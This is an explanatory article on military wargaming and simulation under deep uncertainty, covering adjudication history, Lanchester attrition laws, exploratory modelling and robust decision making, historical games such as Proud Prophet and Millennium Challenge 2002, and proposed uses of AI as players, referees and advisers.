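# Wargaming and simulation with AI for poorly understood, fast-moving conflicts

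## What is a wargame, and what makes a future war hard to prepare for?

A wargame is a contest in which players make decisions about a conflict and then face consequences determined by rules, a referee or a model. Armed forces have used wargames for about two centuries, mostly to train officers and to find weak points in plans. Since about 2023, some have also used artificial intelligence (AI) systems as players, referees and staff assistants. A wargame lets a military practise for an unprecedented war without risking lives. Such a war is still hard to prepare for, because whoever writes the game's rules has to rely on assumptions about a conflict that nobody has seen.

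Specialists have never agreed on a definition of a wargame, and Bae (2022), in *Forging Wargamers*, describes the debate as still heated. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) chose a definition centred on players, whose decisions shape events and who must then make new decisions in response. It chose this over NATO's official definition, which mentions rules, data and procedures but not players. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, which has no official standing, has since put players first as well. It requires human decisions, friction (anything that gets in the way of a plan) and consequences to which the players must respond. By that definition, a contest between automated systems is analysis, not a wargame, though this is open to dispute now that software can act as a player.

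### One blockade, treated in four ways

Suppose a hostile navy closes the only large port of an island state. The island burns 10 units of fuel a day and has 300 in its tanks. Every five days, a convoy of five tankers, each carrying 20 units, tries to get in.

A simulation is a model, usually a computer program, that calculates how a conflict develops from stated inputs and rules. Here the most important input is the chance *p* that a tanker gets through. On average the convoys deliver 20*p* units a day, so the tanks run dry after 300 / (10 − 20*p*) days if *p* is below one half. The island lasts 60 days if *p* is 0.25, 150 days if it is 0.4, and indefinitely if it is 0.5. A fuller simulation would go through the blockade day by day and decide at random whether each tanker gets through. One complete execution is called a run (as is one complete play of a game), and a computer can do thousands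 of them. Nobody makes decisions during a simulation run, except through rules a programmer wrote in advance.

In a wargame, people play the sides in a conflict. One team commands the blockading fleet, another governs the island, and a third may speak for an ally that has made a vague promise of help. If the island's team sends the next convoy under a neutral flag, the blockaders must let it pass or fire on it, and firing would be an escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of the conflict. A simulation can still calculate how many tankers sink. The UK Ministry of Defence compares a simulation used this way to an engine, and warns against mistaking it for the game itself. Military staffs also use wargames to play through a course of action, which is a candidate plan they intend to present to their commander. The ministry thinks this is probably the most common use of wargames in defence.

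An exercise would send the island's sailors out to escort a real merchant ship past friendly vessels acting as the blockaders, or have the staff rehearse its orders at headquarters. NATO Allied Command Transformation distinguishes exercises, in which organisers generally assess how well people follow their training, plans and procedures, from wargames, in which players may depart from these. Organisations disagree on where the boundary lies. Connections UK, a forum for professional wargamers, excludes actual forces from its definition of a wargame, while the British ministry counts the US Navy's fleet manoeuvres between the world wars as "live wargames".

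A red team consists of people or software that play the opponent to find weaknesses. Given the island's plan for running convoys, it might propose mining the channel just after the first convoy has passed, when the defenders think it is clear. It can do this inside a wargame or with only the plan and a chart. In British usage, the term also covers any independent, structured challenge to a plan or an assumption, but the narrower sense applies here.

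### Rigid and free adjudication

In a wargame, someone or something has to decide the results of the players' moves, such as whether a convoy gets through. Wargamers call this adjudication, and the two classic methods go back to the Prussian *Kriegsspiel* (German for "wargame").

Schuurman's *A Game of Contexts* (2019) describes the wargame that Georg Leopold von Reisswitz designed and that the Prussian army took up in 1812. Two teams sat in separate rooms and handed written orders to an umpire, who applied the rules and could forbid unrealistic moves. In 1824 Reisswitz's son replaced the game board with a topographical map and added dice and result tables. Each throw gave a definite result that depended on the number and type of troops, the range and the terrain. *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019), a short online history, says that the chief of the general staff saw a demonstration that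 year and within weeks obtained a royal order for every regiment to have a set.

This is rigid adjudication, in which predetermined rules and data settle the outcome. In 1873 the Prussian officer Jakob Meckel criticised it with an example that Schuurman retells. Three platoons attack two entrenched ones across open ground and lose a third of their men on the way. The survivors equal the defenders in number, so the tables still give them a good chance of winning. Meckel objected that their morale would have suffered long before that point. He also found the calculations too slow. He proposed that the umpire reassess the situation after each round and choose new odds, which made the game more realistic but very probably even slower. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois went further and dropped dice, tables and detailed rules altogether. In this approach, called free adjudication, the umpire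 decided each outcome by professional judgment and explained the reasons in the discussion afterwards.

The free game does not seem to have neatly replaced the rigid one from the mid-1870s on, as is usually claimed. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, collected 18 Prussian rulesets from 1824 to 1903 and found that dice remained central. Her list omits Verdy's book, and printed rules are imperfect evidence of what umpires did in practice. One ruleset abolished dice and another left them to the umpire's discretion, but both date from 1903. By then the German type of game had spread to most of the major militaries, as Vego (2012) notes in *German War Gaming*.

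Most present-day games mix rigid and free adjudication. Rules or a model produce a result, and the umpire may change it, which the UK Ministry of Defence calls semi-rigid adjudication. Rigid rules work well for the parts of the blockade that engineers have measured, such as the range of a torpedo, but badly for the ally's cabinet, because nobody has a table for how ministers react to a burning tanker. A free umpire can handle a move that no rule-writer expected, but may become the dominant player.

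Computed adjudication is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) of the US Naval War College write that players can dispute a human referee's ruling on whether a carrier survived a missile salvo, but often accept the same ruling from a model without question. Their essay is based on professional experience and reports no experiment.

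### What games are for, and why they do not predict

Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College wrote in 1966 that a game can give commanders experience in making decisions or information to help them decide, and that its designers should choose one as the main aim. Teaching games are meant to give experience. An officer who has committed the island's last escorts in a game and lost them remembers it differently from one who has only read about such a loss.

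Some games that seek information are exploratory. Their organisers do not yet know what the problem consists of, and they watch for factors that nobody had listed, such as what the ally will want in return for its help. Other games test a hypothesis, for instance that the blockaders will not fire on a neutral flag. In *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, the British Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub has its analysts write down their hypotheses or expectations before they design the game, and then build the game so that it yields the data they need. Even so, one play in which the blockaders hold their fire is thin support for the hypothesis, because other players might have fired.

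For this reason, wargaming professionals agree that a game does not predict. The British and NATO handbooks say so, as does the *Wargaming Handbook* (2024) from CICDE, the French joint doctrine centre. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, by Benjamin Jensen and two co-authors for the Washington think tank CSIS, also concedes the point, though it argues for putting far more AI into games. A single play can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, because players choose differently from the same starting position and chance also affects the result. The benefits of a game are thought to be qualitative: it raises questions that nobody had asked, shows the trade-offs, and gives players practice against an opponent who reacts. Several games with different players or starting conditions allow firmer conclusions.

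The consensus is perhaps better read as a rule of caution than as a finding. The UK Ministry of Defence itself cites some evidence from K. C. Green (2005) that role play forecasts decisions in conflicts better than a single expert or game theory does, and it credits several historical games with foresight. The rule forbids treating the result of one game as a forecast. In the foreword to Bae's volume, James Sterrett of the US Army Command and General Staff College complains that many senior officers expect an "electronic oracle" that passes or fails their plans.

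### Three kinds of ignorance

The blockade also shows the different kinds of reasons the oracle would fail. We can write the outcome as *y* = *f*(*x*, *θ*, *e*), where *x* is what the island does, *θ* is the set of measurable quantities, *e* is what the enemy does, and *f* is the relation that determines the outcome from these. A planner may not know *θ*, *e* or *f*.

Unknown values are the easiest kind of uncertainty to handle. Nobody knows the chance *p* that a tanker gets through, but trials and intelligence can narrow the estimate, and an analyst can run the simulation for every plausible value. The result may be a wide range, such as 60 to 150 days, but it still answers the question.

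That method fails when the relations between causes and effects are unknown. The formula for the island's fuel assumes that five tankers sail every five days, whatever happened to the last convoy. But after the first sinking, crews may refuse to sail, which would stop deliveries even though *p* has not changed. Or the sinking may bring in the ally's navy, which would end the blockade. Trying every value of *p* from 0 to 1 would not reveal these possibilities, because the formula leaves out reactions to a sinking. A conflict has unknown dynamics when the relation between actions and outcomes is itself uncertain. New weapons make the problem worse because there is no record of how they change a battle.

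The enemy's intentions are also uncertain. The blockading navy may want to starve the island, extract a concession within a week, or cover a landing elsewhere. The planner cannot learn which from more data about the port. The enemy has reason to conceal its aim, may not have settled on one, and can change it after seeing the island's preparations. Wargame designers imitate this uncertainty by hiding each side's movements and leaving some actors' aims unclear.

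In practice the three overlap. For example, the value of *p* depends partly on how hard the blockaders intend to try. Compton and colleagues similarly note that large computer models of war rely on assumptions about everything from the adversary's behaviour to the physics of untested systems. Those assumptions compound across thousands of ships and aircraft and several days of fighting, but the result can still look scientific.

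### Two senses of short timelines

"Short timelines" in a future war can mean two things. Commanders may have only minutes to make a decision during the conflict. For example, the captain of an escort ship who detects an incoming missile has no time to convene a staff. Militaries may also have only months, or less, to buy equipment, train crews and write plans before the conflict starts.

A single wargame can cover both months and hours. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, by Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield of the US Army War College (2025), describes a three-day student game about an invasion of Taiwan. The first day covers a six-month crisis, the second has two turns of a month each, and the third covers 72 hours of fighting in two turns. Even on the third day, teams had an hour just for their reconnaissance plan, longer than any escort captain would have.

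Wargames can be quick to set up. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the US Joint Staff asked the designer of a commercial board game at 10 a.m. for a game of the crisis, and play began by 3 p.m. Analysis takes longer. The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub aims to give preliminary findings within 48 to 72 hours and a written report typically within two to four weeks. That is fast enough to change preparations that have months to run, but too slow to help during an engagement, when commanders have only what they learned beforehand and whatever help a machine can give in the time available.

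### The AI terms

A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and produces text in reply to instructions. It can draft an order or speak for a foreign minister in a game. It can also state falsehoods fluently. The US Army War College instructors used such models to help adjudicate their Taiwan game and had to correct invented details by hand.

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools such as a database or a route planner. For example, an agent asked whether the next convoy should sail might look up the tides, run a simulation and revise its plan before answering, whereas a language model on its own would just write an answer.

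A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. It does not have to contain a language model. For example, a program that ranks incoming missiles by danger is a decision-support system. The person's role may be only a formality, because automation bias can lead a commander to approve what the software has in effect decided.

A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval for each action, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. (Wargamers also use "human in the loop" in another sense, for a game that has a human referee or human players.) If the escort's captain says nothing, the ship doesn't launch an interceptor under the first arrangement but does under the second. If the interceptor then hits an airliner, some philosophers and lawyers would call this a responsibility gap, meaning that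 no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm because nobody foresaw or controlled what the machine did.

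## How can a simulation help when nobody knows how the war would unfold?

A simulation can show under which assumptions a plan fails, even if nobody knows which assumptions are true. Analysts run it many times, changing both the input numbers and the rules that connect causes to effects, and look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of the runs. One run under one set of rules is a poor guide, because the choice of rules can decide who wins.

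### One battle under two laws

Suppose a Blue force of 100 units meets a Red force of 200, and each Blue unit is three times as effective as a Red one. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two laws of attrition (the wearing down of forces by losses) in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Red wins this battle under one law and Blue under the other.

Lanchester's square law covers aimed fire, in which each shooter picks out an individual target. The rate at which a side loses units then depends only on how many enemies are shooting at it. Let *B* and *R* be the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting. If one Red unit knocks out *k* Blue units a minute, one Blue unit knocks out 3*k* Red units a minute, so:

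d*B*/d*t* = −*kR*  and  d*R*/d*t* = −3*kB*

If *k* is 0.01, Red knocks out 2 Blue units in the first minute and loses 3 of its own. Blue has done more damage, but it has lost 2% of its force and Red only 1.5%. The gap then widens because the side that shrinks faster also loses firepower faster.

We can find out how the battle ends by multiplying the first equation by 3*B* and the second by *R*. Both right-hand sides become −3*kBR*, so 3*B* × d*B*/d*t* equals *R* × d*R*/d*t*. These are half the rates at which 3*B*² and *R*² change, so both quantities fall at the same rate and the difference *R*² − 3*B*² stays constant. At the start it is 40,000 − 30,000 = 10,000. When the last Blue unit is gone, *B* is zero and *R*² must be 10,000, so Red wins with 100 units left.

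The linear law covers area fire, in which the shooters shell a stretch of ground without seeing individual targets. A shell that lands on crowded ground hits more than one that lands on nearly empty ground, so losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters:

d*B*/d*t* = −*cRB*  and  d*R*/d*t* = −3*cBR*

Here *c* is another constant. Red's losses are always three times Blue's, however many units remain on either side, so 3*B* − *R* stays constant at 300 − 200 = 100. When Red has none left, 3*B* is 100, and Blue wins with about 33 units.

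Lanchester gave an example in which 100 Blue men with machine guns face 1,200 Red riflemen, and each machine gun is worth 16 rifles. At long range, with both sides spread along a front, Red loses 16 men for every Blue gunner and runs out first. But if the riflemen lose half their number advancing to close range, where soldiers can aim at individual men, Red wins, with a strength of 600² = 360,000 against Blue's 16 × 100² = 160,000. A commander can thus change which law applies during a battle.

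Better measurements of the weapons might not be enough to predict who wins the battle of 100 against 200. Blue has to be more than four times as effective as Red to win under aimed fire, and more than twice as effective under area fire. If trials show that Blue is between two and four times as effective, the result depends on which kind of fire the two sides use.

### What past battles can settle

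Analysts have tested Lanchester's laws against records of real battles. *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (Dupuy Institute, 2016) counts nine such tests, eight of them done by other researchers without the institute's knowledge. None established the square law, and none really established the linear law either. All nine used data that the institute had compiled, so they are not fully independent of one another.

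*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) fits the basic Lanchester laws to detailed daily data from the two Second World War battles. None of the laws fitted particularly well or consistently beat the others. Lucas and Turkes concluded that the choice of law does not matter, because with the right coefficients each gives about the same result.

Lucas and Turkes fitted each law to battles that had already happened, so their result doesn't contradict the example of 100 against 200. A planner has to predict a new battle, and laws that fit past battles equally well can give different predictions for it. Suppose a trial between 100 Blue and 100 Red units opens with three Red losses for every Blue one. Both laws reproduce that ratio if Blue units are three times as effective as Red ones. With 200 Red units, however, the square law predicts only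 1.5 Red losses for every Blue one at the start, while the linear law still predicts three.

Davis (1995) writes in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat* that Lanchester's equations are a poor basis for describing most combat, though he finds them useful for explaining simple points. Computer simulations may apply the equations within a short interval and then change the coefficients as the terrain or the defender's preparations change. Good simulations also let the losing side break off the fight.

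Adding detail to a simulation does not always help. Davis, an analyst at RAND, a non-profit American research institution, examined the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break even against prepared positions. He assumed that the rule held in each sector of a front and asked what ratio would then hold for the whole theatre. With several large sectors, the ratio was closer to 1.5 to 1, because an attacker can mass in a few sectors and make feints in the others. In mobile fighting, where the defender has no particular advantage, it could be 0.8 or 0.9 to 1. These figures depend on the commanders' strategy and on how quickly reserves move, which cannot be learned from more detail about combat within a sector.

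### Exploring instead of predicting

*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), a RAND study for the US Army, tells a fictional story about trying to put everything into one model. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gather the best experts and programmers to build a combat simulation. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so the staff can run only a few cases. Nobody quite understands why it produces the results it does. Then somebody finds a small change that greatly alters the outcome, which embarrasses officials who have justified large purchases by comparing runs. The project eventually fails because it has grown too large and complex, and work starts on its successor.

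Bankes thought it was a mistake to use a combat model for prediction when nobody could test it. Engineers can check a digital wind tunnel against experiments, but they can't check a model of a third world war that way. Adding detail to an untested model makes it look more realistic without making it more reliable. He proposed exploratory modelling instead, in which each run shows what follows from a set of assumptions. Analysts build several small models, vary their structure as well as their inputs, and look for conclusions that hold in all of them.

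The Lanchester battle is small enough to explore by hand. Davis gives a general form of the equations that allows for cases between the two laws. In a simplified version, losses are proportional to the number of shooters times the number of targets raised to a power *q*. Setting *q* to 0 gives aimed fire, setting it to 1 gives area fire, and the values in between stand for a mixture. If each Blue unit is *m* times as effective as a Red one, the same steps as before show that Blue wins when

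*m* > 2^(2 − *q*)

The 2 on the right is there because Red has twice as many units. Blue has to be 4 times as effective when *q* is 0, about 2.8 times when it is 0.5, and twice when it is 1. With *m* fixed at 3, Blue wins only when *q* is above about 0.42. An analyst who reported only the runs at *q* = 0.5 would tell the commander that Blue wins, without mentioning that slightly more aimed fire reverses the result.

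Sensitivity analysis checks how much a model's results depend on its inputs. Bankes complains that in most large modelling projects it is limited to a few spot checks at the end, whereas in exploratory modelling it is the main result. He suggests starting with crude models that run quickly and adding detail only where the answer seems to depend on it. The finished product is an argument that people can inspect, and it might not mention a computer.

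Bankes had war in mind from the start. Lempert and Popper, who later worked with him at RAND, recall that he wanted to know how imperfect models could help with "the next wars rather than previous ones". Bennett, Bankes and Brooks (1997) applied the approach to a weapon-mix problem, which involves deciding how many of each weapon to have.

### Choosing a plan that does tolerably well

Exploration shows where a plan fails, but a commander still has to choose one. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) describe a method for choosing under what they call deep uncertainty, where the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, which model is right, how probable the inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. The method, known as robust decision making, looks for a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible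 futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

Analysts start by sorting the problem into parts. In the Lanchester battle, Blue's choice might be whether to mass its forces or disperse them. The uncertainties outside its control include how effective the weapons are. The two laws are possible relationships between actions and results, and the measure of success could be the number of Blue units left. The analysts propose a plan, and the computer searches hundreds to millions of combinations for cases where the plan does badly. They then revise the plan and repeat the search.

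Minimax regret is a simple way of making "reasonably well" exact. The regret of a plan is the gap between its score and the best score that any available plan could have achieved in the same conditions. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. With invented scores for Blue's two plans, the calculation looks like this:

| Plan | Score, aimed fire | Score, area fire | Regret, aimed fire | Regret, area fire | Largest regret |
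|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mass | 90 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Disperse | 60 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Massing works well under aimed fire because more of Blue's units can shoot at the same targets, but under area fire it mainly gives the enemy a denser target. The largest regret is 40 for massing and 30 for dispersal, so the rule selects dispersal.

A planner who trusted an estimate of the chance of aimed fire would compare average scores instead. Massing has the higher average when that chance exceeds four in seven, or about 57%. The staff may usefully debate whether the chance is above or below that figure, even if they could never agree on an exact value.

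The rule also has a well-known weakness: adding a plan that nobody would choose can change which plan it selects. Suppose the staff add a reckless third plan that scores 120 under aimed fire and 10 under area fire. Its largest regret is 60. But the best possible score under aimed fire is now 120, so the largest regret for dispersal also rises to 60, while for massing it stays at 40, and the rule now selects massing. The choice also depends on the exact scores. In the original table, the rule would have selected massing if massing had scored 41 under area fire instead of 30. A commander should use the regret table to see what the choice depends on and should not treat it as an order.

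The staff could also look for a better plan, such as keeping Blue dispersed until it sees how Red is shooting, and massing only if the fire is aimed. If this plan scored 80 under aimed fire and 65 under area fire, its largest regret in the original table would be only 10. Lempert and colleagues expect that robust plans will often be adaptive in this way. In their test case, on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, no fixed strategy was robust. But an adaptive plan works only if Blue can recognise the type of fire and regroup in time, which may be impossible in a battle that lasts minutes.

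### Games and simulations in turn

Militaries typically assess their forces either in simulations or in wargames with human players, according to a 2019 article from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Analysts can use the two in turn. When players in a wargame do something that nobody wrote into the simulation, analysts can add it as a new factor and simulate it at hundreds of values, which would take far too many games.

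The blockaded island has 300 units of fuel in store and burns 10 a day, and each tanker carries 20. Suppose the player who represents the shipping companies in a wargame refuses to send more crews after ten sinkings. The analysts had not thought of this, so they add a limit on sinkings to the simulation and vary it together with *p*, the chance that a tanker gets through.

If *p* is 0.5, about ten tankers arrive before the tenth sinking. They bring 200 units, which together with the 300 in store last 50 days. If *p* is 0.4, the island lasts about 43 days instead of 150. If the government could persuade crews to sail until 20 ships had sunk, the island would last about 13 days longer with *p* at 0.4. Raising *p* to 0.5 without changing the crews' limit would add only about 7 days. The simulation therefore gives the staff a reason to look into insurance and compensation for crews as well as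 escorts.

The next game can test that. The island's government offers the crews compensation, and the organisers watch whether the shipping player keeps sending ships and how the blockaders respond. The blockaders might publish the names of the dead sailors, which would give the analysts another factor to include. However, a naval officer playing the shipowner may not react as a real shipowner would.

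*Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (Davis and Bracken, 2022) proposes designing models, simulations and wargames as families. It also discusses decision aids for players that draw on theory, history, earlier games and exploratory simulation.

### The mechanism nobody thought of

The main objection is that a sweep (a set of runs that covers many combinations of assumptions) includes only the mechanisms that somebody has put into the models. Ten thousand runs may even make the plan look safer than it is. Bankes concedes that analysts cannot examine every plausible model. Lempert and colleagues hope for a range wide enough to include something close to whatever happens, but they cannot guarantee it.

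Lanchester expected the square law to suit air combat well, because aircraft shoot at individual targets and many can attack the same one from different directions. Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, used data from various air campaigns and found that the fighting did not obey a tactical square law. Instead, attack and defence behaved differently, in a way they say nobody had observed before. The sweep of *q* above would have missed this, because it used the same value for both sides.

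A sweep does not have to be complete to expose a bad plan. If a plan fails in one plausible run, the claim that it is safe is wrong, whatever else the analysts left out. A long series of successes is much weaker evidence that the plan is safe, since the analysts may have left out the mechanism that would make it fail.

Analysts can also vary effects without knowing their causes. They can stop the convoys on day 10, day 20 or day 30 and see whether the island survives. These runs cover a refusal by the crews, a strike by harbour pilots and any other reason for the ships to stay in port. They miss effects that nobody has imagined, such as the ally's navy joining the blockade. But a single forecast would miss those too, along with most of the possibilities that the sweep includes.

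These replies are weaker against an enemy who studies the plan. Unlike bad weather, an opponent looks for gaps in the analysis and may choose a method of attack because the defenders have not considered it. This is why red teams and algorithms that search for enemy moves matter. Making every range as wide as possible does not solve the problem, because almost any plan will then fail in some scenario. Somebody has to judge which failures are plausible enough to worry about, and nobody can verify that judgment before the war.

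### Using AI for wider and faster sweeps

People have used AI for this work since well before language models. A person cannot easily see what the failures in a sweep of thousands of runs have in common. Lempert (2015) lists classification algorithms as a tool for finding out, a step called scenario discovery. In the Lanchester battle, such an algorithm might find that Blue always loses when *q* is below 0.4 and Blue's units are less than three times as effective as Red's. A commander can remember those conditions and ask scouts to check for them.

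Newer proposals would use AI to widen the range of behaviour in the models. Davis and Bracken want AI to help players, and the simulated decision-makers inside models, understand how an uncertain or mistaken adversary might see the situation. They focus on wars between states with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, where models have to allow for both a catastrophe without a winner and an outcome in which one side gains. The CSIS essay on wargaming argues that letting more people use generative AI in analytical games would bring more diverse ideas to foreign policy. These are arguments about what AI could do, not trials showing that it leads to better plans.

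Language models could help in two ways. They can list reasons why a convoy might not sail, some of which may be new to the staff. But they learned from text that people wrote, so even a long list may be incomplete. They can also write code. Bankes thought that inflexible software limited exploratory modelling because changing a model's structure took so much work. Having a language model draft ten versions of the blockade simulation would reduce that work, though somebody would still have to check that each version does what the staff intended.

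At least one prototype for military staffs aims to speed up planning. It starts with a course of action for each side, repeatedly changes the friendly one, and runs a combat simulation to see whether the change helps. Its designers had to allow for limited computing power in the field and a lack of data to train the AI. Such a tool can examine more plans than a staff could in the same time. But if it tests them all against one enemy plan in one simulation, it may find a plan that works only because of the simulation's mistakes. In the Lanchester battle, a search that used only the square law would keep producing plans that mass Blue's forces, however fast the computer. To find a robust plan, the software would also have to vary the enemy's plan and the simulation's rules, which would use up much of the time it saves.

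## What have games shown about wars that nobody had fought?

Wargames have exposed serious flaws in war plans before any enemy could, and at least once a navy changed its plan as a result. The evidence that games prepare people for an unfamiliar war is weaker. Much of it consists of examples chosen after the war, and in one notorious case the organisers overruled a result that would have stopped the game.

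### The US Naval War College and Japan

From 1919 to 1941, the US Naval War College taught largely through wargames, with students playing both sides. The historian Norman Friedman writes in an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution that each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the plan for a war with Japan. The 1923 rulebook, which historians discussed in the Hoover Institution's online seminar *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), had 110 pages covering gunfire, torpedoes, mines, submarines and aircraft.

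Chester Nimitz, a graduate of the college, commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war. In 1960, some fifteen years after the victory, he told the college's students that so many people had played out the war in the game rooms that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". His remark is the best-known testimony for the games, but a second essay from the Hoover Institution treats it as part of a myth. Jon Scott Logel, a professor in the college's wargaming department, said in the seminar that the college and Nimitz agreed on the familiar wording by letter in 1962.

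The claim is not literally true. Nimitz himself made an exception for the kamikaze attacks. Friedman said in the Hoover Institution seminar that American intelligence was poor, so the game designers did not know how good Japanese torpedoes were or how thick the deck armour was on enemy ships. Their damage rules also left out lucky hits, so the British battlecruiser *Hood*, which blew up in battle in 1941, would have survived in a Newport game. In the early 1920s the college's president, William Sims, gave British ships more powerful guns than they really had, because he wanted to show that the United States had got a bad deal in the Washington Naval Treaty. The American fleet came out ahead when the correct figures were used.

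The college's 1933 Big Game is better evidence than Nimitz's recollection. The war plan then was for the fleet to steam straight across the Pacific and relieve Manila. In the game, the Americans won the naval battle, as they usually did, because they had more ships. But the college's evaluator, Captain Van Auken, noticed that most of the American battleships had underwater damage and that Manila had fallen before the fleet could get there. The damaged ships would have to anchor in the southern Philippines, which had no floating dry docks, and run their pumps until they sank. The Japanese would go home, repair their ships and win the war.

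Van Auken found the flaw by asking what would happen after the players stopped. His account went to the Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's senior officer, who replaced the dash to Manila with a step-by-step advance. Friedman says the navy fought the war of 1943–45 that way. The lesson would hold even if the game's rules were wrong about Japanese torpedoes, because a fleet with many leaking battleships needs a dock regardless of what damaged them.

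The college's influence did not last. The navy soon moved it from the Chief of Naval Operations' office into the educational system and stopped seeking its views on the design of new warships. Friedman could not find out why. Some older habits also survived the lessons about aircraft. Reviewing Hal Friedman's *Blue versus Orange*, a history of the college in 1945–46, Moretz notes that battles between surface ships were still prominent in the college's teaching in 1946.

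### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the United States played a wargame called Proud Prophet, designed by the economist Thomas Schelling, about a war with the Soviet Union. It tested demonstration nuclear strikes, limited nuclear war, attacks on the Soviet leadership and other strategies that had supporters in Washington. In May 1982 President Reagan had signed a directive that called for the ability to "sustain protracted nuclear conflict", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*. Paul Bracken, who took part in the game, writes in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff played in secret, using real war plans.

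The game ended in a nuclear exchange that ruined the world. The last message read, "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." Rautenbach (2025) says in *Play to prevent* that the result shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled.

The timing fits, but Rautenbach asserts the influence without documenting it, and other events were moving Reagan in the same direction. That autumn he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed.

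Other players might have stopped sooner, but even one run can weaken the case for a strategy that depends on both sides stopping. After serious players fail to stop, the strategy's supporters have to explain why real leaders would do better. Proud Prophet showed that problem to people who could change the plans, which probably mattered as much as anything in its design.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

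US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, which combined computer simulations with live exercises. It was meant to "demonstrate and assess" a concept called rapid decisive operations in an imagined war set in 2007. Blue represented the United States. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the forces of Red, a hostile state on the Gulf.

Red attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated the US naval battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified documents. Accounts differ on how many ships Blue lost. The journalist and scholar Micah Zenko gives 19 sunk. Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), cites a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface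 warfare, who judged that the losses included major warships and amphibious ships. According to the report, the exercise's controllers ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper writes that the controllers reached that figure by working backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to carry on.

From the start, Red could not begin significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. The controllers had also let Blue's fleet into the Gulf unopposed, although Red had planned to lay mines and fire on American ships from unidentified merchant vessels. After the attack on the fleet, the controllers changed the night rules twice, and the last version let Blue start fighting on land while Red could only defend itself. On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions straight to the officer playing Red's chief of staff. Van Riper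 says that Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy after that.

Blue also had an unrealistically large supply of missile interceptors. It fired 67 more than it could have had in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from the success of Blue's missile defence.

The controllers had reasons, some of them mundane. They lacked the staff to run Blue properly at night. They refused to let Red shoot down a chartered airliner because the computer that handled Blue's deployment was short of memory and could not stop or change its run. Red's forces on the computer had to match the live events, and troops who had travelled to the exercise could not simply go home when the simulation sank their fleet. Restoring the ships so that the troops could train was defensible, but treating what followed as a test of the concept was not.

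Joint Forces Command did treat it as a test. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in the War on the Rocks essay *Six Rules for Wargaming*, say that its credibility never recovered. (Anderson had been on the Red team.) They recall that Van Riper went public because the deputy commander declared three concepts "validated", and they add that the command never released an independent analysis. Van Riper had an obvious interest in the argument, but his report rated several limits, such as the one-sided news coverage that Blue enjoyed, as having only a minor effect on the assessment.

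His report stayed secret for more than two decades. The Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for its release, and then released only part of it. Nate Jones, who made the request while at the National Security Archive, has since written that the findings foreshadowed the challenges the United States met in Iraq in 2003. The resemblance is loose, since the insurgents in Iraq used roadside bombs, while Red attacked a fleet. Both enemies were willing to fight with cheap methods that planners had discounted, but such likenesses are easy to see afterwards.

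### Many invasions of Taiwan

Playing the same war many times is one way to address the weakness of a single run. CSIS played 24 runs of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026, using rules based on military history and operations research to settle most outcomes. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, reports that China failed to take the island in most runs, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

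The four conditions for that result are more useful than the tally because a government can work on them before a war. Taiwan's own forces had to resist, and American forces had to join in quickly, have bases in Japan, and have plenty of missiles that could hit Chinese ships from long range.

However, the 24 runs shared a set of rules, so an error in how those rules treated anti-ship missiles could have tilted many of the results in the same direction. The game also began with China's decision to invade and left out nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence about whether Beijing would attack or whether a losing side would escalate.

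### Games about crises with AI

Governments have no record of a crisis between major powers in which both sides relied on modern AI, so researchers have turned to games. Rautenbach argues for "experimental wargaming", in which researchers simplify a game, vary one factor, such as whether players have an AI adviser, and play it dozens or hundreds of times. If the teams with the adviser escalate more often, the adviser is a likely cause.

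Testing whether an AI adviser changes players' decisions takes many teams. If 12 of 20 teams with an adviser opened fire and only 8 of 20 without one did, the difference could be due to chance. Even if every team had the same 50% chance of firing, a gap at least that wide would turn up in about a quarter of such experiments. Researchers would therefore need more than 40 teams, and even 40 teams of busy officials are hard to assemble.

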